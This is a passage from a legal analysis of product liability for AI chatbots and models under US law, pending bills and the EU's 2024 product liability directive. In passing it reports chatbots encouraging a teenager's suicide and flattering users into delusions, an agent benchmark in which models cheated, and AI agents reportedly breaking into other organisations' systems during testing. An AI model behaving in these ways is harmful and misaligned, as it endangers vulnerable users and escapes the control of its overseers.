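The law on what counts as a product was also unsettled. Section 402A, which Florida follows, lists tangible products such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products. The judge found a Florida trial court's 2022 decision about Lyft, the ride-hailing company, to be a useful precedent. A man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

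Garcia's complaint objected to both content and design. The content was the chatbots' sexual conversations with her son and their remarks about suicide. The alleged design defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged defects, and she allowed the product claims to go ahead as far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

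Lawyers have summarised this ruling differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the court explicitly rejected the defendants' sweeping argument about software, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open. The defendants did lose their all-or-nothing argument, but Mondaq's caution is sensible because the judge classified the app as a product only for some of Garcia's allegations.

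It is unclear how her distinction applies to a model's trained behaviour. An age check clearly belongs to the app. But if training makes a chatbot likely to encourage a suicidal user, a claimant could call that tendency a software defect, and the developer could reply that each response is expression. The heart patient whose chatbot agreed that his pills were poison would face the same reply if he pleaded that the model was too agreeable, so he would be safer pleading that the app lacked a medical filter.

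Earlier rulings on social media support the same conclusion. The judge in *Garcia* cited a California state court that had found Facebook as a whole more like a service than a product. The state court did not decide how to treat features such as Facebook's recommendation algorithm. The federal court in California that examined platforms feature by feature had found some features comparable to tangible goods. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, since one concerned a whole platform and the other concerned individual features. Chambers regards *Garcia* as extending the feature-by-feature approach to chatbots.

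This approach probably brings part of the alternative-design requirement into states that have rejected it. A Florida claimant does not have to prove a safer design, but her claim must be about the app itself rather than its words, and the easiest way to do that is to name a missing feature. Naming a feature is still much less work than proving that it was feasible, worth its cost and likely to have prevented the injury.

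Mondaq reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits, so Garcia never had to prove any of this. The judge had not asked her for a safer design when deciding that the app was a product. A jury in a strict state might have doubted her proposed age check, because the app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024, and a check that enforced that rating would have let her fourteen-year-old son in. She would have needed to argue for a higher age limit or tighter limits on what teenagers could discuss.

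Another of her allegations fits negligence better. She said that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot model in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that the founders then left to start their own company. A jury could treat Google's refusal as a sign that the danger was foreseeable. But withholding a product is not an alternative design, so the allegation would do little to support a claim under section 2(b). The judge also allowed Garcia's negligence claim, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

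The law professor Eric Goldman was unimpressed by the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he expects it to encourage more suits and thinks such early victories may give claimants "false hope". He also thinks claimants' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". *Garcia* seems to support the prediction of false hope better, since the case ended before the plaintiff had to prove defect and causation.

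### What the Raines propose and how OpenAI answers

California does not require the Raines' lawyers to propose a safer design, but they propose several. They list the old refusal rule, automatic endings to conversations, age checks and parental controls. They also say that ChatGPT should have notified Adam's parents or sent him to a person who could help.

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, also treat OpenAI's written instructions as a defect. They allege that from May 2024 the company told ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed suicide, while also telling it not to encourage self-harm. They call this an unresolvable contradiction. Their remedy, a consistent set of instructions that put users' safety first, would have needed no new technology. But they would still need to test the model to show that different instructions would have changed its behavior.

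The two sides disagree about what went wrong, and their explanations suggest different alternative designs. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. If that was the problem, the obvious remedies are shorter conversations or a separate filter that works equally well at any conversation length. The Raines' lawyers call this explanation a distraction. They say the logs show that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and they blame the removal of the refusal rule. On their account, restoring that rule would have achieved far more than limiting the length of conversations.

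The complaint also reproduces an October 2025 post in which Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. The post helps the family because it suggests that OpenAI could restrict these conversations and still run a successful product, but it also helps OpenAI by identifying a drawback that a jury would have to include in B. Altman gave no figures and wrote the post six months after Adam's death, so it is only modest evidence of what was feasible in April 2025.

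OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also denied that ChatGPT caused his death. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's argument that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

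These two defences are hard to reconcile. A company that has trained its chatbot to give crisis messages must have foreseen that some users would talk about suicide, and California's tests cover any reasonably foreseeable use. A teenager's use can be foreseeable even if the usage policies forbid it.

The crisis messages are more useful to OpenAI on causation. If Adam ignored a hundred of them, a jury could reasonably doubt that another would have saved him. The family's strongest proposals are therefore those that would have worked without his cooperation, such as ending the conversation or alerting his parents.

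### The coordinated cases

In February 2026 a judge coordinated the claims in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one court could manage them together, without deciding whether they had merit. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve cases then. Some claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, and others that it gave their relatives information about how to harm themselves. When Mondaq surveyed the cases, the judge had not resolved whether OpenAI owed the Raines a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused Adam's death.

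Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after using ChatGPT. A state case centres on her death, and a federal case brought by his estate centres on his. OpenAI wanted the federal case paused. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything.

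The federal case could end differently from the state case, even though both concern the same chatbot and include strict liability and negligence claims. The two courts have different rules about evidence of later repairs, so a state jury is more likely than a federal one to hear that OpenAI has since added the safeguard the family proposes.

In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked for the suit to be dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. These arguments do not depend on whether a safer ChatGPT was possible, so if the judge accepts them, the case may end before anyone has to consider an alternative design.

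### Suits by state governments

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. The states used the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June. The eight states' suits followed an August settlement between state attorneys general and Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

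The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law.

A state that sues OpenAI for deception has to show what the company told the public and why it was misleading, but not how engineers could have made ChatGPT safer. For example, if OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and advertised them as reliable anyway, a deception claim could succeed even if nobody could have fixed the problem. A design claim under section 2(b) would fail in that case. If OpenAI instead admitted the weakness, it could avoid the deception claim even if a cheap filter would have fixed the problem.

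Evidence from the states' suits may still help injured people. The complaints refer to whistleblowers, safeguards that users can easily get round, and new models released after too little testing. If documents about what OpenAI knew and which safeguards it considered become public, they would be valuable in a design case. But an injured person in a strict state must still prove an alternative design in her own claim.

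In the same week, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco, which they expect to join the coordinated cases. California is a convenient place to sue OpenAI because the company is based there. It is also one of the easiest states in which to bring a design claim, so the growing number of suits does not show that claimants could meet the stricter test.

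### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, the bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal claim that a person could bring in any state. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a developer would be liable if the claimant proved any one of four things had caused the harm:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
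- The system did not match an express promise the developer had made.
- The system was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The alternative-design requirement comes next, in nearly the same words as section 2(b) of the Third Restatement. The heart patient would fail both tests if nobody knew how to stop his chatbot from agreeing with delusions.

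The bill has an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, a term it takes from the Restatement's comments and puts into the statutory text without defining it. If Congress is assumed to have meant what the Restatement's drafters meant, judges would almost never apply the exception to a useful general-purpose model. But a judge who relied on the words alone might apply it to a company that knew its chatbot encouraged suicidal users and released it to children anyway. Connecticut's courts already treat a manifestly unreasonable design as an ordinary basis for liability, so this broader reading is plausible.

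Another clause, based on the malfunction doctrine, would let a jury infer a defect "without proof of a specific defect" if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from defects and did not result solely from something else. OpenAI argues that Adam's own conduct at least contributed to his death, but the word "solely" means the Raines would not have to rule out every other contribution to rely on the inference.

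It is less clear whether the inference would also excuse a claimant from proving an alternative design. The exception for manifestly unreasonable designs begins "Notwithstanding paragraph (1)", the paragraph that contains the requirement, but the clause on inference does not. A developer could argue that Congress showed in the exception how to lift the requirement and chose not to lift it for the inference. The claimant has the better argument, because proving a safer design would nearly always require identifying the defect it would cure, which would make the inference almost useless.

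A claimant also would not have to argue about alternative designs if the system broke an applicable safety statute or regulation, because the bill would treat the system as defective with respect to the risks that law addressed. If a regulation required chatbots to stop discussing suicide methods with minors, a family could prove a defect by showing that ChatGPT had continued to do so. Compliance would count in the developer's favour but would not protect it completely.

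### Does strict liability get round the requirement?

The fourth ground could make the requirement much less important. A separate subsection makes the developer strictly liable for a defective system even if the developer "exercised all possible care" in design or distribution. If a claimant can win on this ground without proving an alternative design, few lawyers would choose the first ground, which also requires proof of carelessness.

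The text supports that reading. The alternative-design clause refers to a defective design "as described in subsection (a)(1)", which is the ground about carelessness. Strict liability is in (a)(4), which uses the language of section 402A, the source of the consumer expectations test. There would also be little reason to mention care "in the design" if strict liability applied only to manufacturing defects.

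A developer would point out that the same clause applies the requirement to claims that a system is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", and that the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" appears in the fourth ground but not in the first. The cross-reference to (a)(1) might be a drafting mistake. On this reading, strict liability would still have a purpose, because it would cover manufacturing defects, such as training data that a faulty script let in, and a claimant who proved an alternative design would not also have to prove that the developer was careless.

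The first reading seems slightly stronger, because courts usually give effect to an explicit cross-reference. But it would oddly require people who accuse the developer of carelessness to prove a safer design, while exempting people who allege no fault. Judges may doubt that the sponsors copied section 2(b) intending to let everyone ignore it.

The difference between these readings would decide the heart patient's case if nobody knew how to fix his chatbot's tendency. On the first reading, he could argue that an ordinary user would not expect a chatbot to endorse the belief that his medicine was poison, and he could win even though nobody could have built a better chatbot. On the second, he would probably lose unless the judge allowed the malfunction inference or the manifestly unreasonable exception.

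The bill's sponsors say in its findings that unpredictable liability endangers the public and businesses, and that a federal framework would give developers certainty. A federal claim would make some things more predictable, including whether AI systems are treated as products, which *Garcia* left partly unresolved. But states disagree about whether plaintiffs must prove a feasible alternative design, and the bill's current wording would replace that disagreement with one about how to read a cross-reference. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that states whether the requirement applies to strict liability.

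### Would easier state rules survive?

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections that align with "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". California's rule would probably survive. The alternative-design requirement applies to a "liability action", which the bill defines as an action under its own federal provision. A suit under California law would not be such an action, so the Raines could continue to rely on *Barker*.

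A developer might still argue that a state cannot treat a design as defective if it would not be defective under federal law. That argument looks weak because the clause expressly permits stronger state protections. The developer's best reply would be that the clause covers only safety rules that legislatures enact, not courts' rules about who must prove what, but nothing in the text makes that distinction.

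In strict states the bill could only help claimants, by giving them a second claim. A Texan whose state claim failed for lack of a safer design could try the federal strict liability ground. Even if that ground also required an alternative design, the bill would let her recover reasonable lawyers' fees and litigation costs if she won, which might make it easier to pay for an expert. It would also make unenforceable any contract term that waived a user's rights or unreasonably limited the developer's liability.

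Durbin introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The Illinois bill

Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) resembles the AI LEAD Act but would be harder on claimants. As introduced in February 2026, it has no strict liability ground, no exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and no clause on inferring a defect.

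| | AI LEAD Act | Illinois bill |
|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant prove an alternative design? | Yes for careless design; disputed for strict liability | Yes |
| Can the claimant win without one? | Yes, if the design is manifestly unreasonable, and perhaps by inference or strict liability | Not on a design claim under the bill |
| Relevant date | Sale or distribution | When the product left the developer's control |
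| Presumption in favour of the defendant | None | Yes, for documented testing or risk management |
| Existing state claims | Survive unless they conflict | Survive unless they directly conflict |

The Illinois bill's most useful idea is its broad definition of an alternative. The claimant could propose a different "product release" or "method of development", which includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning. This would answer part of Ramakrishnan's objection that design law has no proper place for a developer's decision to release a model. A hospital attacked by someone using a model that was very good at hacking could argue that the developer should at first have offered the model only to vetted security teams.

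The alternative must not significantly impair the product's usefulness to its "intended and legitimate users". The hospital could disregard any loss to criminals, but it would have to account for honest programmers who had to wait. A proposal to withhold the model from everyone would fail because legitimate users would get nothing. The heart patient could propose longer tests, but he would have to show that they would have reduced the risk, presumably by showing that the developer would have acted on the results.

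Some of the bill's wording would cause trouble in court. A developer would be liable "only if" the claimant proved careless design, inadequate warnings *and* a broken promise about the product. Read literally, this would require the Raines to prove all three to win anything. The AI LEAD Act uses "or" in the equivalent list, and Edly-Allen probably meant the same. In a design claim, the claimant would also have to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses of the system. The drafters presumably meant that the developer had failed to account for them, since a careful developer would have done so.

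The bill would also presume that a product was not defective if the "deployer" had met several conditions. These include documented testing in line with industry best practice, disclosure of foreseeable risks, and a data sheet for the state attorney general that describes the training data and the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. The deployer must also have reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and "considered alternatives". A second presumption, for deployers with a reasonable risk management policy, has much easier conditions. It is unclear how either presumption would protect a developer that does not itself offer the model to users.

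These presumptions would add little to a design claim in which the claimant already had to prove a safer alternative. Their main benefit might be that they encourage companies to keep records. To qualify for the first presumption, a company would have to write down its tests and the alternatives it had considered. The heart patient's lawyers could then search those records for a medical filter that the company had considered and rejected. The second presumption weakens this benefit because a company could qualify for it with a policy document and much less testing.

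Illinois claimants could largely avoid these problems by suing under the state's existing product liability law, which would still apply except where it directly conflicted with the bill. If judges found no conflict, a person without an alternative design would sue under the existing law, and the bill would matter mainly to people with a good one. But if judges decided that the new requirement conflicted with an easier existing rule, the bill would leave many claimants worse off.

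### Other proposals in Congress

Members of Congress added several proposals in the autumn of 2026. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September about AI agents that act outside their users' control, Hawley argued that technology companies should be liable for agents' attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make agents' developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*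 (Wu, 2026).

Both ideas concern people who never chose to use the model that harmed them. A hospital hacked by an AI agent was not a consumer of the product, so it cannot rely on what it expected as a consumer. Whether the hospital must prove a safer design is therefore especially important. A law that made the developer liable for the attack itself could make that proof unnecessary.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a separate draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The effect on design claims would depend on whether "AI laws" meant only statutes written for AI or also the general product liability rules that courts apply to it. If it meant only the statutes, families could keep suing OpenAI in California under *Barker*. If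 it also covered the general rules, they could lose the rule that lets them win without proving a safer design, and their claims would depend on how Congress defined the new duty of care.

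## How European law decides whether a product is defective

European Union law does not require an injured person to propose a safer design. Since 1985 it has made manufacturers liable, without proof of carelessness, for products that lack the safety people are entitled to expect. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, keeps that test and extends it to software. A directive is an instruction to the EU's 27 member states, each of which has to write the rules into its own law. This one applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. (The published text gave 9 December until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.)

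### Which products and which losses

Software is a product under the directive whether people install it or use it over the internet, so the argument in *Garcia* that an app is a service would fail. But information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of e-books or media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

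A developer could compare its chatbot's medical advice to that column. The comparison seems weak, because a person wrote the column, whereas software generates the chatbot's replies as it runs, and the directive's preamble accepts that software can cause damage "through its execution". But no court has applied the new directive yet, so the heart patient's lawyers would be wise to criticise how the chatbot behaves in long conversations as well as the sentence about his pills.

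Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

This leaves out many of the victims that American proposals are meant to help. A hospital could not recover the cost of a cyberattack, and a company could not recover the cost of losing files that an AI agent deleted. People whose identities an agent stole would have no claim for lost money alone. A patient injured because the attack interrupted her treatment could sue if the model was defective, and the hacker's role would not reduce what the developer owed her.

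The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes. A company that builds volunteers' free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers are not.

It is less certain whether the exclusion covers a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software maker's guide to the new rules, doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify. That seems right, because the directive elsewhere treats products supplied free of charge as commercial if the supply has a business character. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, and a model released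 only as weights may not fit that description.

Like American product liability law, the directive mostly does not cover stolen and unreleased models. A developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor "put it into service", which means using it commercially in the Union for the first time. A company might be liable if it used an unreleased model to run its European customer service, but probably not if it tested the model in California, even if the model escaped and damaged someone's computer in Lisbon.

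### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but European courts decide what the public at large is *entitled* to expect, which may be more or less than people actually expect. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users.

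Several of these circumstances matter for chatbots. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the preamble mentions the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous tendency by saying that it emerged from training and nobody chose it.

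Under Article 7, a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one is already on sale or arrives later, and the same applies to updates. Gray Swan's finding that a rival's agent cheated almost eighty times less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash would therefore not by itself establish that Google's model is defective. But the word "sole" implies that a court may consider a better product along with other evidence.

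Courts must also consider a recall or similar safety measure, including a voluntary one. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would be an example. An American federal court would exclude much of this evidence if the company acted after the injury. A European court would consider the withdrawal, but would not presume from it that the update was defective.

### How judges have treated safer alternatives

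Article 7 does not mention whether the manufacturer could have avoided the danger. Judges interpreting the 1985 directive, which used nearly the same test, disagreed about whether this matters.

Claimants' best precedent is *A and others v National Blood Authority and another*, a 2001 decision of the Queen's Bench Division in England. It concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products. When most of them were infected, doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but nobody could test a particular donation for it. The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions. The judge, Michael Burton, disagreed. He held that the difficulty and cost of precautions and the product's benefit to society were all irrelevant, because considering them would bring back the inquiry into fault that the directive was meant to remove.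 He found that the public had not been warned of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood.

The case is less helpful against AI developers for two reasons. First, the infected blood resembled a manufacturing defect because it differed from what the authorities meant to supply. Burton extended his reasoning to products made as their maker intended, but he did not have to apply it to one. Second, he found that the authorities could have taken precautions that materially reduced the risk, so the claimants could have pointed to an alternative even if avoidability had mattered.

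Another English judge took a different view in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (Hickinbottom, 2016), holding that an artificial hip fitted in 2007 was not defective, although it later fractured. *Product liability revisited* (McAdams, 2017) explains that the judge treated safety as relative and weighed the product's potential benefits against its risks. He also accepted that the ease of removing a risk could, in an appropriate case, affect how much safety the public may expect. A claimant can therefore use a safer design as evidence without having to produce one.

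DAC Beachcroft, the firm that had defended the hepatitis claims, predicted in *The Consumer Protection Act revisited* that all manufacturers would welcome the judgment. The academic article *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) objected that the judgment rejected much of Burton's framework and gave little guidance to replace it. The criticism is fair, since decisions can be hard to predict when a judge may consider everything.

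In a later case, patients sued over metal-on-metal artificial hips that the same manufacturer had put on the market in 2002. The judge, Andrews, included avoidability, cost and the balance of risks and benefits among the legally relevant circumstances. The patients lost because they could not prove that the hip had a materially greater risk of failure within ten years than a comparable hip, according to Mondaq's *England & Wales High Court judgment in metal-on-metal hip group litigation*. They had to show that the product was worse than existing ones, but did not have to propose a better design. By that standard, a chatbot that was no more dangerous than its rivals might not count as defective, even if all of them were dangerous.

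German law gives alternatives a more formal role. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice heard a claim from a driver who blamed a stroke on side airbags that had gone off when the car hit potholes. The court held that a manufacturer must adopt the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible and that it can reasonably be expected to take. A safer alternative counts only once it is ready for series production. If no design can remove the danger, a court weighs the danger against the product's benefits to decide whether the manufacturer should have sold it at all. The Federal Court of Justice did not decide whether the airbags were defective, and sent the case back for further findings.

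The first part of the German approach is close to section 2(b). Under the second part, unlike section 2(b), a manufacturer can be liable for a danger that nobody knew how to remove. The second part may not help many people injured by general-purpose models, however, because a model with enormous benefits would pass that test as easily as California's. Under Burton's approach, the benefits would not count.

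The new directive does not settle this disagreement. "All circumstances" is broad enough to include avoidability, as Hickinbottom thought, and the rule about better products makes sense only if courts can consider those products. But the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour is closer to Burton's view. Britain has left the EU, so its judgments are at most persuasive in the member states, and the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

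### Getting evidence and using presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The heart patient could probably meet this condition with his transcript and medical records. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form, and the developer may have to compile new documents from the information it has. But Article 9 does not require the developer to run new experiments, so if nobody tested the model in long conversations, the patient will receive no results from such tests.

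The new duty to disclose evidence will be a bigger change in Europe than it would be in America, where discovery is already broad. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports the Belgian government's acknowledgement that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules. The firm also warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, and these could include frank advice about a launch.

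Article 10 contains five presumptions. The developer can try to disprove any of them.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds its tests of long conversations |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | It does not keep the safety logs that the law requires |
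| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Defect | The chatbot calls a man's heart pills poison |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A user harms himself after a chatbot encourages it |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Only the developer's engineers can interpret the test data |

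The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the American malfunction doctrine but is stronger. Once the conditions are met, a European court must presume a defect and the developer has to disprove it, whereas an American jury may choose not to infer one.

The presumption about safety rules will probably become more useful with time, because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Courts will also have to decide which of the Act's duties count as product safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered.

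The last presumption is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is "likely". This helps in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability, but it may do little for a claimant whose evidence indicates a less than 50% chance of either.

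### The development-risk defence

Under Article 11, a developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer's own ignorance does not excuse it.

This defence is much narrower than New Jersey's exemption for products with no feasible alternative, because it covers only dangers that nobody could have discovered. Burton held in the hepatitis case that a known risk falls outside the defence even if nobody can tell which products carry it. AI developers are often in a similar position. They know that their models sometimes encourage delusions, but they cannot predict in which conversations. A developer whose model has a discoverable danger that nobody can remove may win under section 2(b), but it could not use this defence.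 The injured people would still have to show that the model was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that hosts its own chatbot therefore remains responsible for defects that a later update introduces. Someone who publishes a model's weights can offer a new version but cannot make people install it, and the preamble excuses manufacturers when an owner fails to install an update.

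The drafting leaves some doubt about which date applies to the development-risk defence. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the company put the product on the market "or" while the product was within its control. A developer might argue that it can choose the earlier date. But one passage in the preamble refers only to the period of control, which supports the claimant's reading that the developer must keep up with what researchers discover after launch.

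### The Raines' case under the directive

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in Germany in January 2027, and a sixteen-year-old there dies after the kind of conversations that the Raines allege. His parents would have to prove a defect, a loss that the directive covers, and a causal link between the two. They would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that it could have built a safer chatbot.

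His death is covered, although national law determines whether his parents can claim for their own losses as well as his. The main dispute would be whether the chatbot was defective. The parents would argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's self-harm. A ban on such conversations in the usage policies would not protect the developer, because children foreseeably ignore such rules and Article 15 stops companies from excluding liability by contract. The developer would reply that the chatbot repeatedly directed their son to crisis services, and that nobody can expect software to prevent every suicide.

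The parents could still cite the alternatives the Raines propose as evidence. If the developer had an older model that refused these requests, or already ended conversations for copyright reasons, a judge might conclude that the public could reasonably expect the same protection for a suicidal teenager. Under Hickinbottom's approach or the German one, that evidence could decide the case. But if the parents' proposed filter did not work, they could still win on the chatbot's behaviour alone.

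Through disclosure, the parents could obtain the moderation records and any tests of long conversations. If the developer withheld these, the court would presume a defect. The parents might also argue that encouraging self-harm was an obvious malfunction, though the developer would dispute that if the conversation had changed gradually over several months.

Causation would be the hardest part, as it is in California. The parents would have to show that the chatbot's unsafe behaviour contributed to their son's death, but not that a particular safeguard would have prevented it. If they proved the defect, they could ask the court to presume causation, because self-harm is the kind of harm that a chatbot encouraging it would typically cause. The developer could try to rebut this presumption with evidence of an earlier illness. It could also ask the court to reduce its liability because the boy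 was partly at fault, though a court may be reluctant to find fault in a child in crisis.

The development-risk defence would probably fail, because OpenAI has already acknowledged publicly that safety training may weaken in long conversations.

### Are the presumptions too generous or too narrow?

Businesses have complained that Article 10 is vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, wants the European Commission to issue guidance on the article's presumptions.

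The directive already makes liability independent of fault, but a claimant normally has to prove a defect. Industry objects that the presumptions could turn this into liability for almost any harm a complicated product causes. A claimant who shows that a defect is "likely" can leave the developer to prove that a model that has had billions of conversations was safe enough. That would be difficult, but a developer with good records could show that dangerous replies are extremely rare, and the court could decide that the public is not entitled to expect greater safety.

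Claimants, by contrast, worry that judges will apply the presumptions narrowly. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, where nobody disputes the defect, but developers will dispute nearly every claim about a chatbot. Judges also decide case by case whether proof is excessively difficult. A developer could cite Ramakrishnan's point that courts can judge a model's behaviour without understanding its weights, and argue that the heart patient needs no help with proof.

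The claimants' concern seems better founded for the presumption about obvious malfunctions than for the one about technical difficulty, because the preamble mentions AI directly when discussing the second. How easily claimants can use that second presumption may also vary by country. Sweden and Finland have proposed requiring only "difficulties" rather than "excessive difficulties", which would make it easier to use. Member states generally may not adopt rules stricter or looser than the directive's, so Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this change is allowed.

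### Implementation and the withdrawn AI directive

Many member states are likely to miss the directive's deadline of 9 December 2026. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, published in the official gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline will have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law as consistently with the directive as the old law's wording allows.

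The development-risk defence, which lets a developer avoid damages for a danger that nobody could have discovered, will also vary by country because the directive allows countries to restrict it. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence altogether, while Germany retains it except for genetically engineered products.

Products on the market before 9 December remain under the 1985 directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. A change to a model would generally qualify only if it altered the model's original performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's first risk assessment had not foreseen, and also changed or increased the danger. A routine programming update probably would not qualify, but an update that unexpectedly made a chatbot flatter users and endorse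 their delusions might.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. The directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in those claims, which matter most to people and organisations the product directive doesn't cover, such as the hospital after a cyberattack. These claimants now depend on each country's ordinary law of fault.

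*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October over whether to bring such rules back. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly got into other organisations' systems during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new law to cover testing and development, which the product directive largely leaves out.

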